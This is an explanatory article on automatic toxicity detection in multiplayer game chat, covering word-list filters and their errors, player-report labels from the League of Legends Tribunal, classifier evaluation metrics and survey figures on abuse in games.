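# Automatic toxicity detection in game chat: classifiers, training labels and errors

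## Game chat and what a toxicity classifier has to decide

Multiplayer video games put strangers into a match and usually let them type messages to their teammates or to everyone present. Most messages are about the match, but some are abusive, and a popular game produces far more messages than human moderators can read, so publishers use software to check them. A toxicity classifier is a program that takes a piece of chat and returns a category, such as "acceptable" or "hate speech", or a score that rises with the likelihood of abuse. Based on the result, the publisher may hide the message, mute or ban the sender, or send the case to a moderator. The simplest classifiers check words against a list, while others learn from examples that people have already labeled.

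"Toxicity" in this field means abusive or disruptive communication, as each game or study defines it. These definitions differ so much that a percentage of "toxic" messages means little without the definition used.

### The chat log

The raw material is a log with one row per message. A row typically holds the time, the sender, the sender's team, the audience (teammates only, or everyone) and the text. This is an invented extract from a team shooter:

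| Time | Sender | Team | Audience | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:04 | P1 | Red | All | glhf |
| 00:09 | P6 | Blue | All | u2 |
| 01:31 | P2 | Red | Team | 1 hp kill him |
| 01:40 | P3 | Red | Team | f*** this lag |
| 03:12 | P2 | Red | Team | nice one |
| 03:15 | P2 | Red | Team | git gud noob |
| 05:50 | P4 | Red | Team | go back to the kitchen |
| 08:22 | P6 | Blue | All | ggez |

An outsider would understand perhaps half of this chat. "Glhf" means "good luck, have fun", and the reply "u2" means "you too". "1 hp" means an opponent has almost no health left, so "kill him" is a request for help. "Git gud" means "get good" and is addressed to a weak player, while "ggez" ("good game, easy") mocks the losing side.

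A detector trained on ordinary prose may well score "kill him" as a threat, even when a player in a shooter is only talking about the game. Training on game chat reduces that mistake but causes the detector to miss some real threats. Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023), in *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, describe ToxBuster, a classifier built with the game company Ubisoft, and warn that it may score phrases as neutral that would be threats in everyday language.

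"Nice one" is sarcasm if P3 had just died through a silly mistake and praise if P3 had just won the round, but the log above does not record which happened. The people who labelled ToxBuster's training data had the same difficulty, since they saw every earlier chat line in the match but no game events.

The lines are also very short. Yang and colleagues counted an average of 2.41 words per line in Dota 2, a team battle game, 3.20 in the shooter Rainbow Six Siege and 4.01 in the fighting game For Honor. The news-site comments used to train Detoxify, an off-the-shelf detector, averaged 54.63. *Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Multiplayer Games* (Schurger-Foy, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) used 28.9 million messages from Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III, and its totals work out to about two and a half words per message. At that length, one unfamiliar abbreviation or typo can obscure most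 of the message.

Much of a message's meaning therefore depends on earlier lines. Schurger-Foy and colleagues had an annotator mark whether each toxic message would still be toxic on its own. Half of them would be in Dota 2, but only 11% in Modern Warfare III. The 11% figure is tentative because it rests mainly on one person's reading, the sample included only matches with at least ten messages, and many Modern Warfare III players also talk by voice, which the researchers could not hear. The game's publisher, Activision, also filters its text chat, and the researchers suspect that players phrase their abuse to get past the filter.

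### What counts as toxic

The game industry has tried to replace the word with something more exact. The Fair Play Alliance is a coalition of game companies, and the ADL (Anti-Defamation League) is an American organisation that campaigns against hate. The Fair Play Alliance and ADL's *Disruption and Harms in Online Gaming Framework* (2020) avoids "toxic" because people use it for anything from a clever move by an opponent to serious abuse. Its broad term is "disruptive behaviour", conduct that spoils a player's experience or breaks a community's norms. "Harmful conduct" is the part of this that causes significant emotional, mental or physical harm. The framework sorts disruption into eleven categories:

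| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Unintended disruption | misunderstood tactics; a phrase whose offensive meaning the player does not know |
| Aggravation | stealing loot; typing "ggez"; relentless messaging |
| Antisocial actions | dismissing new players as "noobs"; "git gud"; constant blame |
| Abuse of play | sabotage; deliberately losing; quitting in anger |
| Cheating | aiming software; selling accounts |
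| Harassment | group bullying; urging someone to self-harm |
| Hate | insults based on actual or perceived identity, including coded ones |
| Extremism | white supremacist ideology |
| Dangerous speech | comparing a group of people to insects |
| Inappropriate sharing | malicious links; spam; disinformation |
| Criminal or predatory conduct | threats of violence; grooming; publishing a home address |

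A text classifier cannot detect a player stealing loot or losing on purpose, so its builders have to shorten the list of behaviours. Yang and colleagues adapted the list into eight categories, ranked by severity: hate and harassment, threats, endangerment of minors, extremism, scams and advertising, insults and flaming, spam, and other offensive text. The choice of categories has a large effect on the totals. They labelled 32% of their Siege lines toxic, but over a third of those lines were spam, the largest category, and their example of spam is a string of random letters. They also deliberately over-sampled busy matches and matches with reported players. For both reasons, the 32% is not a reliable estimate of the rate of abuse in Siege.

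Schurger-Foy and colleagues instead asked whether a message would put other players off. They adapted the definition behind Perspective, Google's tool for scoring online comments, which concerns remarks that drive people out of a discussion. In their version, a message is toxic if, given the context, it is hateful, disrespectful or otherwise "likely to discourage other players from engaging with this player". Under their rules, swearing that is not aimed at another player is acceptable, and taunting someone for playing badly is toxic only if the sender does it constantly.

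These schemes classify two lines from the invented match differently. The framework lists "ggez" as an example of aggravation and "git gud" as an example of an antisocial action. Under the engagement-based definition, both are single taunts about skill, so neither counts as toxic. A classifier that flags both lines is therefore correct under the framework but produces two false positives under the engagement-based definition.

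Neither standard is clearly better. The engagement test is closer to what a publisher cares about, but it requires the annotator to guess how a stranger would feel. The framework is more concrete, and it lets a publisher record "ggez" as disruption without punishing anyone for it. Its creators concede that what is acceptable depends on context: players of fighting games accept insults that would be out of place in a social simulation, and typing "I love you" to a friend is different from sending it repeatedly to a stranger.

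Most disputes in practice arise from confusion between swearing, trash talk and targeted abuse. "F*** this lag" contains the rudest word in the extract, but it is aimed at a slow connection and insults nobody. Even careful annotators can mislabel such lines. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 lines labelled toxic that ToxBuster had missed, and judged that annotators had marked five of them for profanity that was not toxic in use. "Go back to the kitchen" contains no rude words, but it attacks a player for being a woman or sounding like one.

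"Git gud noob" sits between the two. In *Perceptions of Harm in Online Gaming*, Kowert and Kilmer (2024) define trash talking as "putting down or making fun of other players". They distinguish it from flaming (emotionally charged or contrary statements), hate speech (insults based on religion, ethnicity, nationality or other personal information) and threats of violence. They also cite scholars who regard trash talk as an accepted part of competitive games and would not call it toxic. They surveyed 100 players and 34 player-safety professionals and found no significant difference in how severe the two groups considered trash talk and flaming. The professionals rated both as more common, but this gap is hard to interpret because they were rating what they saw at work, where complaints arrive all day, while players were rating what they saw in games.

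### How common abuse is

Most prevalence figures come from player surveys, so they depend on players' memories, who responds and how the questions are worded. For *Hate speech and hate-based harassment in online games*, Wells, Romhányi and Steinkuehler (2025) surveyed 602 players aged 13 to 25 in spring 2022. They recruited them mostly through schools and universities in the coastal southwest of the United States. Of these players, 84.9% reported encountering hate speech in online games, but the average frequency was 1.9 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), which corresponds to "rarely". The researchers asked about statements such as "white genocide is real", so the results may not include slurs typed in anger.

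*The Price of Hate in Online Games* (Steinkuehler, 2025) reports that 38.2% of about 600 players of the same ages had been direct targets of identity-based harassment. Players more often objected, reported the offender or withdrew than joined in. Withdrawal was more common among women and people who played less, and direct targets were the most likely to leave for good. The most active players were also the most likely to report hateful behaviour, so a publisher that relies on reports gets the fewest from the players who are most likely to leave.

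Kowert (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Toxicity Tax*, a newer and broader survey of 1,945 English-speaking adults who play online games in the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, China, Japan and South Korea. In the survey, 60% had avoided a game or platform because of its community's reputation, 66% had turned off voice chat because of toxic interactions, and 45% had permanently left a match or game because of how another player treated them. These are also self-reports, and an English-only questionnaire is poorly suited to surveying players in Japan or China.

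It is unclear whether toxicity in online games is declining. The company Bryter surveyed 1,004 women in the United States and the United Kingdom who play at least monthly, and Byshonkov (2026), in *Bryter*, reports that toxicity is falling but still affects half of them. In earlier ADL surveys of American adults, the share who had experienced harassment in online games rose from 74% in 2019 to 81% in 2020. The populations and questions differ, so the surveys cannot be combined into one trend.

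Counts of actual messages are rarer. In late summer 2026 it emerged that almost anyone could retrieve old chat from the shooter Counter-Strike 2, and the website CS2 Tracker searched 5.5 million messages from 494,946 players for offensive words beginning with f, r and n. Petryszyn (2026) reports in *Toksyczność w Counter-Strike 2 ma gigantyczną skalę. 204 miliony obelg rocznie* that the site found such words in 2% of messages and 17.6% of matches, and that 7% of players had used at least one. Such a search misses all abuse that uses other words. Its counts are also easy to inflate. The player at the top of the site's racist and homophobic rankings had been typing slurs on purpose, along with a link to the site.

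The count helps explain how 85% of players can have met hate speech while meeting it only "rarely". If slurs appeared at random in 17.6% of matches, a player would have an 86% chance of being in at least one such match within their first ten. Nearly everyone who plays regularly will say yes when asked if they have ever met hate speech, even if the rate changes.

### Units and moments of decision

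The figures 2%, 7% and 17.6% all describe the same chat but differ in what was counted. A classifier's designer also has to choose what to count.

The smallest unit a classifier labels is the word. ToxBuster assigns a category to each word because its annotators highlighted the shortest run of words that fit a category. Labeling words suits a system that masks part of a message. The most common unit is the line of chat, which the publisher can block or let through.

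Penalties apply to players, so someone has to turn flagged lines into a judgement about a player. One way is to count the flagged lines in a match. Yang and colleagues found that players whom others had reported for chat more than three times averaged five flagged lines per match. Schurger-Foy and colleagues instead averaged their classifier's verdicts on everything a player typed in a week, then used that average alone to predict whether other messages by the same player were toxic. Their balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of toxic messages caught and the share of acceptable messages passed, reached 74%. Guessing would score 50%. A player's record evidently helps predict toxicity, but it would be a crude rule for single messages, since a friendly "glhf" from a player with a high weekly average would count as toxic.

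The information a classifier can use depends on when it acts. Before a message appears, the system has only the earlier lines and must decide almost at once. Schurger-Foy and colleagues define the task this way because nobody sees a blocked message, and they cite research in which quick moderation works better than delayed moderation. During play, the publisher can still mute a sender for the rest of the match, but the other players have already read the first insults. After the match, the whole log and any player reports are available, and a moderator has time to review them. Yang and colleagues propose acting automatically at this stage against players flagged by both the classifier and other players, which would leave moderators free for the unclear cases.

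### Counting the errors

Suppose that a classifier processes 1,000 lines, of which 100 are toxic under the chosen definition. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The 30 acceptable lines that the system flagged are false positives, and the 40 toxic lines that it missed are false negatives. Precision, the share of flagged lines that are toxic, is 60 of 90, or 67%. Recall, the share of toxic lines that the system flagged, is 60 of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate, the share of acceptable lines that it flagged, is 30 of 900, or 3.3%. People often confuse this rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which here is 33%.

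The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either of them is low. It is 0.63 for the toxic lines, and 0.96 for the acceptable lines when "acceptable" is treated as the category to find. Studies then report an average of the two scores. Macro F1 counts both categories equally and gives 0.80. Weighted F1 counts each category by its size, here 100 toxic lines and 900 acceptable ones, and gives 0.93.

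The weighted score makes performance look better than it is. A program that never flagged anything would have a weighted F1 of 0.85 on these lines, but a macro F1 of 0.47. Yang and colleagues report a weighted average precision of 83% for ToxBuster on the Siege dataset, where about two thirds of the lines are acceptable. For threats, one of the rarer and more serious categories, precision was 32% and recall was 23%.

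All these numbers also depend on the threshold, the score above which the system flags a line. If a stricter threshold on the same 1,000 lines left 40 flags, 36 of them correct, precision would rise to 90% and the false-positive rate would fall to 0.4%, but recall would drop to 36%, leaving 64 toxic lines unflagged. Schurger-Foy and colleagues note that a working system should base its threshold on the estimated harm from missing a toxic message and from wrongly flagging a harmless one. That harm differs between a system that hides one line and one that bans an account.

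## Word lists and spelling rules

The oldest way to detect abusive chat is to compare each message with a list of forbidden words. Publishers still do this, usually with extra rules for variant spellings. In the invented match above, a list containing "noob" and the f-word would flag "git gud noob" and "f*** this lag". It would miss "go back to the kitchen" unless the publisher had anticipated the whole phrase and added it.

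Märtens, Shen and colleagues (2015) describe a rule-based system step by step in *Toxicity Detection in Multiplayer Online Games*. They collected the chat from 12,923 matches of DotA, the predecessor of Dota 2, played on one online platform over five days in February 2012. After they removed cancelled matches, draws and a few matches with unclear results, 10,305 remained.

### Sorting the words

The program first splits each line at the spaces, leaving punctuation attached to words. It keeps capital letters because players use them to shout. The researchers found that standard language tools, such as spelling correction, worked badly or not at all on this chat. But the players used a small and repetitive vocabulary, so simple rules could cover much of it.

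A pattern rule checks for particular characters, such as the "!" at the start of a typed command. A list rule checks whether the word is on a list. A letter-set rule reduces the word to its different letters, ignoring their order and any repetition, and compares the result with the letters of a listed word. Together these rules sort words into ten categories. An invented line, "gj NOOOb back mid ;)", would come out like this:

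| Word | Matching rule | Category |
|---|---|---|
| gj ("good job") | list | praise |
| NOOOb | letter set of "noob" | bad |
| back | list | DotA slang |
| mid | list | DotA slang |
| ;) | smiley rules, and possibly the symbol pattern | smiley |

The wink could match two categories, so the program ranks the categories and uses the highest-ranked match. Smileys have rank 50 and symbols 40, so the wink counts as a smiley. Praise (100) outranks bad words (90), so a word that matched both would count as praise.

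The rules covered only about 16% of the 286,654 distinct spellings in the chat. Because players often repeat common words, the rules still categorised more than 60% of the words in an average match. The researchers wrote no rules for non-English insults, so the system missed all of them.

The letter-set rule catches the most odd spellings. "Noob", "NOOOOOOOOb", "nooobbbbb" and "noonb" all use only the letters b, n and o. The rule caught 224 ways of writing the word, counting differences in capitals. One of them was "boon", which is also an ordinary word for something helpful. In DotA it was probably an insult, but in a game with spells called boons, the same rule would flag a player asking for one.

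"Bonobo" and "bonbon" have the same letter set as "noob", but Märtens and colleagues found neither in their data, and they judged the false positives from other letter sets to be negligible. That result depends on the vocabulary of DotA players and may not hold elsewhere. "Idiot" has the same letter set as "ditto", which a player might type to agree with a teammate. "Moron" has the same set as "norm" and "Mormon", so a publisher that applied the rule to "moron" would flag every use of "Mormon", the name of a religious group. Small spelling changes also easily escape the rule. "Noobs" has an extra letter and "n00b" has zeros in place of the o's, so each needs its own entry.

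### Telling insults from swearing

The study defines toxicity as profane language that a player uses to insult or humiliate a teammate. A bad word alone does not make a message toxic, because players also swear at the game or call themselves noobs when apologising for a mistake. The researchers therefore looked at the words around each bad word.

For every bad word, they took the whole line and any lines the same player had sent to the team within one second of it. This rejoins some insults that a player has split over two messages, though one second is very little time to type another word. In these passages, they counted every sequence of one to four consecutive words that included a bad word, using only players with at least ten matches. They then judged by hand which of the 100 most frequent sequences of each length were toxic.

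A single word counted as toxic if someone could understand it as an insult, so "moron" counted but "crap" did not. A longer sequence had to direct an insult at a person. "Shut the f***" therefore counted but "f*** this" did not, so the complaint about lag in the invented match would not be flagged. The final list had 134 entries: 45 single words and 89 longer sequences.

The single words partly cancel the benefit of the longer sequences. The method was meant to spare players who mock themselves, but if "moron" is enough to flag a line, then "sorry, I'm such a moron" is flagged too.

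The system found at least one toxic remark in 6,528 of the 10,305 matches, or 63%. Of these 6,528 matches, 90% had five or fewer such remarks, and the worst had 22. The 63% share is far higher than in the Counter-Strike 2 search, but the DotA list also included everyday insults, so the difference does not show that DotA players were ruder.

It is also unclear how accurate the 63% is, because Märtens and colleagues had no independent judgements of which lines were toxic and so could not calculate precision or recall. They found that 31% of the flagged remarks came within ten seconds of a kill, compared with 19% of randomly chosen lines. This suggests that the system was detecting anger. But a player who has just died may curse their own luck as readily as a teammate, so the result is little evidence of whether the system could distinguish cursing at a teammate from cursing at bad luck.

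In *Sentiment analysis of player chat messaging in the video game StarCraft2*, Thompson, Leung and colleagues (2017) updated the dictionary that a program uses to estimate how positive or negative a text is, adapting it to chat from 1,000 games. They then tested the program's toxicity detection on another 2,025 games and considered it respectable across regions and skill levels. Commercial filters can do much worse. When Yang and colleagues tested CleanSpeak, which relies on keywords and patterns, its recall was 29% on Siege chat and 3% on Dota 2 chat.

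### Innocent words and disguised ones

Word lists block harmless text that resembles a forbidden word, and they miss forbidden words that players have disguised. *The Word Filter*, a help page for the mobile game Clash Royale, acknowledges both problems.

In May 2025, an Overwatch 2 player tried to write that their teammates might be raccoons, and the game displayed "rac****s". The asterisks cover a racial slur within the word, so the filter was evidently looking for those four letters anywhere in the text. According to Dexerto's *Overwatch chat filters ban players from mentioning OW2’s top esports team*, the filter also hindered discussion of Crazy Raccoon, a team that had just won a major tournament. Programmers call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity.

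Short entries censor the most harmless text because they occur inside so many words. PC Invasion reported that the role-playing game Genshin Impact once began blocking the letter pairs "me", "ca" and "mi", probably because of a bug. Players found that "castle" became "**stle" and "amigo" became "a**go".

A filter can avoid blocking "raccoons" by matching only whole words, but it would then miss the slur when a player attaches it to another word. A publisher can also list exceptions. AccelByte's *Chat profanity filters*, a manual for a chat service for game studios, shows how to give each forbidden word its own "false positive" and "false negative" lists. A studio could enter "raccoon" in the first and known disguises of the slur in the second. Someone still has to discover each case, usually after it has affected a player.

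Disguised spellings are even harder to list. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes the usual methods: players put spaces or punctuation between letters, swap or drop letters, and replace letters with digits. If each letter of a five-letter word has one look-alike symbol, a player can write the word in 2⁵ = 32 ways. An optional full stop in each of the four gaps multiplies this by 2⁴ = 16, giving 512 spellings.

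Designers use general rules to catch altered spellings, but these rules also match harmless text. A filter that ignores spaces will catch "n o o b", but it will also find "noob" in "no objective". A filter that accepts any word one letter away from "idiot" will catch "idi0t" but also block "idiom". Adjusting such a rule to miss fewer insults usually makes it block more harmless messages, and vice versa.

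In October 2025, during a public test of Call of Duty: Black Ops 7, players noticed that the chat masked the name of a rival game, Arc Raiders. PC Gamer's *Activision says 'Arc Raiders' censorship in Call of Duty* reports that the filter allowed either word alone and blocked only the pair. Some players suspected corporate jealousy. In *Activision’s Ban on ‘ARC Raiders’ in Black Ops 7 Explained*, Activision told the journalist Grant Taylor-Hill that its system listed "Arc" as an alternative form of an inappropriate word and flagged it when "Raiders" followed. An entry meant to catch a disguised word had therefore blocked the name of a game.

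The name "Arc Raiders" had already caused trouble in the chat of Electronic Arts' app, and in February 2026 it did so again in Bungie's shooter Marathon. A writer for Kotaku (2026) tested the Marathon filter and found that it blocked only the exact phrase, letting through "arcraiders" and "arc" and "raiders" with several spaces between them. The filter therefore stopped people who typed the name normally, but anyone could evade it by adding a space.

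Altered spellings get through even in children's games, which have the strongest reasons to filter chat strictly. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) found that the platform had masked parts of 88,273 of 2,040,839 chat lines. It usually caught common swear words but often missed altered spellings.

Publishers can also punish players for trying to get around the filter. *Patch Notes v2.52* (2025), for the car-football game Rocket League, warns that reported players may be banned for this. This lets the publisher keep the filter less strict, but it relies on other players to report disguised words after they have already read them.

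### Where word rules still help

Word rules are fast to run and to change. A computer can look up a word almost instantly, which matters when a filter has to act before a message appears. An operator can add or delete an entry without training a model. Bungie took "Arc Raiders" off its list within minutes of a popular streamer running into the block, according to GamesRadar+'s *Embark has no hard feelings about Arc Raiders briefly being censored* (2026). An operator can add a newly invented insult just as quickly.

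A list is also easy to inspect. *Toxicity Detection in Multiplayer Online Games supplemental materials* (2015) is an 11-kilobyte text file with the toxic word sequences from the DotA study, which anyone can download and critique. Access to the chat is restricted to protect the players' identities. If a live game published its list, players would know exactly which spellings to avoid.

Players may not learn which rule they broke. Bungie's *Text-based Language Filtering FAQ* tells player groups in Destiny 2 that the company cannot say which term caused the filter to reject their description. It suggests removing likely causes, including links, misspelled words and words from more than one language. The filter uses some context, and Bungie warns that the filter may reject harmless words in languages it does not support. Moderators review filtered text and refine the word libraries, and Bungie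 never bans an account automatically for what a player has written.

Word lists are most reliable for slurs that have almost no innocent use. Even then, a player who repeats a slur to report it triggers the same rule as the player who first typed it. Masking the word in both messages does little harm, but banning both players would be unfair to the one who reported it.

For these reasons, a list works better as part of a filter than as the whole filter. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a system that still includes rules, which the company uses to block new kinds of forbidden content within minutes in response to real-world events. The system also uses small specialised models, which are good at finding listed words but poor at recognising new ones. It passes uncertain cases to much larger models, which are too slow to check every message.

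## Training labels from player reports and community votes

A classifier that learns from examples needs chat that people have judged. Most multiplayer games already collect some judgements by letting players report one another for abuse. If moderators or other players then review the report, the publisher gets a label for the reported player without paying an annotator. Much of what researchers know about such labels comes from League of Legends, a Riot Games title in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base.

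### The Tribunal

From May 2011 until spring 2014, Riot had players judge each other's conduct in a system called the Tribunal. Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015) describe it in *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*. After a match, a player could report any of the other nine players under one of ten categories, such as verbal abuse or intentional feeding (letting opponents kill one's character on purpose). Once a player had a few hundred reports, Riot randomly selected up to five of the reported matches to form a case. The case contained the full chat, the scores and the reporters' reasons and comments, without the players' names. About 100 to 150 experienced players voted on it, and the majority decided.

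In *When Code Governs Community*, Kou and Gui report that reviewers in the Tribunal could punish, pardon or skip, but could not confer there. They quote a Riot employee who told players that they could swear at their own missed shots but not abuse other players.

Riot published each verdict as a majority, strong majority or overwhelming majority decision, but did not reveal the thresholds. To discourage careless voting, it limited how many cases a reviewer could see in a day and set a minimum time for each. It also gave reviewers a ranking and an "accuracy" score, which, as Kou and Gui explain, counted a vote as correct if it matched the majority. Kwak and colleagues found that 81% of cases in North America, 86% in Western Europe and 85% in South Korea ended in punishment. A reviewer who voted to punish every player without reading the cases would therefore have had an accuracy above 80%,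 though it is not known how many reviewers did this.

### Predicting the verdict

In April 2013, Blackburn and Kwak downloaded all 1.46 million available cases from those three regions, covering 6 million matches and 10.9 million reports. In *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (2014), they tested whether a program could predict the verdict from the information the reviewers had seen.

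The researchers first turned each case into a list of numbers, called features. The paper lists 364 features that describe performance in the game, such as kills, deaths and gold earned, for the accused and for the other players. Another 28 come from the reports, including how many teammates and opponents complained and how many of them added a comment. A further 60 describe the chat, mainly how much people typed and how pleasant their words were. These counts add up to 452, but the paper gives the total as 534.

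To measure pleasantness, the researchers used a psychological study in which Americans had rated 1,034 English words from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant). A word's average rating is its valence. The valence of a text is the average over its rated words, counting each word as often as it occurs:

v = (v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₙfₙ) ÷ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here v₁ is the valence of the first rated word and f₁ is the number of times it appears. With invented valences of 7.5 for "good" and 2.5 for "stupid", a player who types "good" once and "stupid" three times has a valence of (7.5 × 1 + 2.5 × 3) ÷ 4 = 3.75. If "noob" is not on the list, it does not affect the result, however often the player types it.

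The measure is crude and separated the two groups only slightly. Punished players averaged a valence of 5.725 and pardoned players 5.779. Even so, the accused player's valence was the most informative feature. The next four were the number of teammates who reported verbal abuse, the number of messages the accused typed in matches reported for verbal abuse, the number they typed in matches reported for offensive language, and the number of comments teammates attached to reports of verbal abuse.

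The classifier was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree learns from a different random part of the data and sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the accused typed more than 80 messages. The forest combines the trees' answers so that the mistakes of single trees tend to cancel out.

Blackburn and Kwak measured the forest's performance with a ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen punished case higher than a randomly chosen pardoned one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The last two columns below show how well the forest identified cases that an overwhelming majority voted to pardon or punish.

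| Features used | Punish or pardon | Overwhelming pardon | Overwhelming punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Reports | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Chat | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Each source alone predicted the verdict about equally well, and combining them improved the predictions, so they must contain partly different information. Clear pardons were the easiest to recognise. The researchers considered this the most valuable result for Riot, because a wrongly punished player may quit the game, while a wrongly pardoned one who keeps offending will collect more reports and return to the Tribunal. In the meantime, that player's teammates face more abuse.

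The area measures how well the classifier ranks cases, so an area of 0.80 does not mean that it was right 80% of the time. A program that punished everyone would have been right in 81% of North American cases, but its area would be 0.5 because it ranks no case above another. Blackburn and Kwak confuse the two measures when they assess whether the classifier could replace the reviewers. They cite a 2013 talk by Riot's Jeffrey Lin, who said that the Tribunal agreed with the company's own staff about 80% of the time, and conclude that replacing the crowd would cause no real loss of accuracy. But the classifier was predicting the crowd's verdicts, not the staff's. Even if it had matched the crowd in 80% of cases, it could have matched the staff in as few as 60%, because the crowd and the staff might have disagreed on a different 20%.

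It is also unclear how accurate the crowd's verdicts were. Two years after the talk, MIT Technology Review's *A Video-Game Algorithm to Solve Online Abuse* (2015) reported, citing Lin, that 98% of the verdicts matched those of Riot's staff. The article does not explain why this differs from the earlier figure of 80%. If 80% is closer to the truth, about one label in five was wrong by Riot's standard.

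### Agreement, regions and cost

Blackburn and Kwak trained one forest on the cases from each level of agreement and tested each forest on all three levels. The forest trained on overwhelming majorities ranked cases best every time, even those that had divided the reviewers. Training on strong majorities worked nearly as well, but training on bare majorities worked much worse. This is probably because a slightly different group of reviewers might have reversed a close vote, so its label is partly due to chance. A developer can therefore gain by leaving contested cases out of the training data, but leaving them out of the test data as well would only make the classifier look better than it is.

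The researchers also tested a random forest trained on North American cases on cases from Western Europe. It predicted verdicts less well than it had for North America but recognised overwhelming pardons equally well. The chat features could be used because Western European players of many nationalities write some English, and more than 99% of the region's cases contained at least one rated word. In South Korea, where players write almost entirely in Korean, the valence scores would have been useless.

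The main practical argument for automation was cost. Riot at first paid reviewers in game points for each vote that matched the majority, and the researchers valued this payment at two cents. Assuming half of the first year's 47 million votes matched, the payments were worth $470,000. But Riot had since stopped paying reviewers, so a classifier would mostly have saved volunteers' time.

The same estimate assumes about 188 votes per case, which is 105 million votes divided by 560,000 players. But the researchers had collected 1.46 million cases, which would mean about 72 votes per case. Neither number matches the 100 to 150 reviewers that Kwak and colleagues give, so it is uncertain how many people's votes determined a typical label.

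### What a verdict covers

A Tribunal verdict applies to a player's conduct over several matches and does not identify the offending lines. If the Tribunal had punished P2 in the invented match for "git gud noob", a developer who copied that verdict to each of P2's lines would teach the classifier that "1 hp kill him" and "nice one" are toxic. League matches in a later study averaged 187 messages from about ten players, so a real case covering five matches would put one label on nearly 100 lines from an average player.

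Some verdicts have little to do with chat. In roughly 60% of cases, players had complained of verbal abuse or offensive language in more than a quarter of the matches. In the rest, most or all of the complaints concerned other conduct, such as deliberately helping the enemy. A text classifier trained on those verdicts would be learning to detect such conduct from the player's chat messages.

The cases also exclude almost all *League of Legends* players. Khaw (2013) cites a Riot designer's figure that about 0.7% of players were eligible for the Tribunal. Even the pardoned players had collected hundreds of reports. The random forest therefore learned to distinguish between two kinds of heavily reported player, and its test results are weak evidence of how it would classify a player whom nobody had reported.

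Frequently reported players do not produce most of the abuse. *Detecting harassment in real time as conversations develop* (Stoop, Kunneman and colleagues, 2019) cites research which found that the 1% of League players who were consistently toxic produced only 5% of toxic speech. A former head of Riot's player-behaviour unit blamed most of the rest on ordinary people having a bad day. Labels that require hundreds of reports will identify few of these people, though their insults may look much the same as those of consistently toxic players.

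### Updating the estimate during a match

The Tribunal could act only long after the abuse. Stoop and colleagues used its verdicts to build a classifier that estimates, during a match, how likely each player is to be toxic. Riot gave them the chat from 5,000 matches with 48,512 players. Stoop and colleagues labeled a player toxic only if an overwhelming majority had voted to punish, and 10.3% of the players met this condition.

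Whenever a player sends a message, the researchers' program adds it to that player's earlier messages and classifies the whole text again. After P2's third line in the invented match, it would classify "1 hp kill him", "nice one" and "git gud noob" together. The classifier is a recurrent neural network, which processes words in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. It returns a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on 4,000 matches and tested it on the other 1,000.

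As each match went on, recall rose because toxic players had more time to reveal themselves, but precision fell because each new message from an acceptable player could trigger a false alarm. The threshold that gave the best F1 score at each moment started low and rose during the match. It rose more slowly when the network had trained on more matches.

The training method may explain part of this pattern. The network was trained only on complete matches but was then used to classify players after a message or two. If short texts scored low because they were unlike the training texts, the best threshold would start low too. The researchers also chose the best thresholds after seeing the test results, so a live system that had to fix them in advance would probably perform somewhat worse.

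Matches averaged 9.7 players, of whom 10.3% were labelled toxic, or almost exactly one per match. This suggests that Riot selected the matches because each contained a player whom the Tribunal had punished. If so, 10.3% is not the share of toxic players in ordinary matches, and precision would be lower where toxic players are rarer. Everyone else was labelled acceptable, including any abusive player whom nobody had reported or whose case had ended in a narrower vote. Some of the network's measured false positives may therefore have been real abuse.

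*Catching cyberbullies in the act*, an interactive essay by Stoop, Kunneman and colleagues, compares the network with a word list on ten matches. The list flags a player after a set number of bad words. With a limit of one word, it catches every toxic player early but raises many false alarms, while a limit of five misses many toxic players. At two of its three settings, the network finds far more toxic players than the list does with a two-word limit, and raises fewer false alarms. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers set the thresholds by trial and error, and the network was trained on 5,000 conversations, the size of the entire collection, so its training data may have included the ten matches.

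The essay also shows what the network had learned. One unit responded to "gj" and "ty" ("thank you"), and another to "mia", a warning that an opponent has gone missing, which suggests a cooperative player. Several linked repeated use of "go" to possible toxicity. The average toxic player also typed much more than the others, which fits Blackburn and Kwak's finding that message counts help predict punishment. A classifier can use this difference, but doing so makes it more likely to flag talkative players who have done nothing wrong. Stoop and colleagues ask whether it is too simple to label a whole person toxic.

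### Who reports whom

All these labels depend on individual players choosing to report an offence, and most players do not. Kwak and colleagues counted an average of 1.8 reports per match, although up to nine other people could have seen the offence. Their data included only matches with at least one report, so the average over all matches must be lower. Yang and colleagues also found that many of the players ToxBuster flagged had no reports against them.

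Most reports in League came from teammates, with whom players have more contact. Riot switched off chat between the teams by default in April 2012, but this does not explain the pattern, because teammates submitted more of the reports about abusive language throughout the period. Opponents reported more often in only one category, offensive names, which everyone in a match can see. Of the matches where only one side reported a name, 23,966 had reports from opponents and 16,339 from teammates. The researchers take this as a sign that players are more forgiving towards their own team when an offence affects both sides equally.

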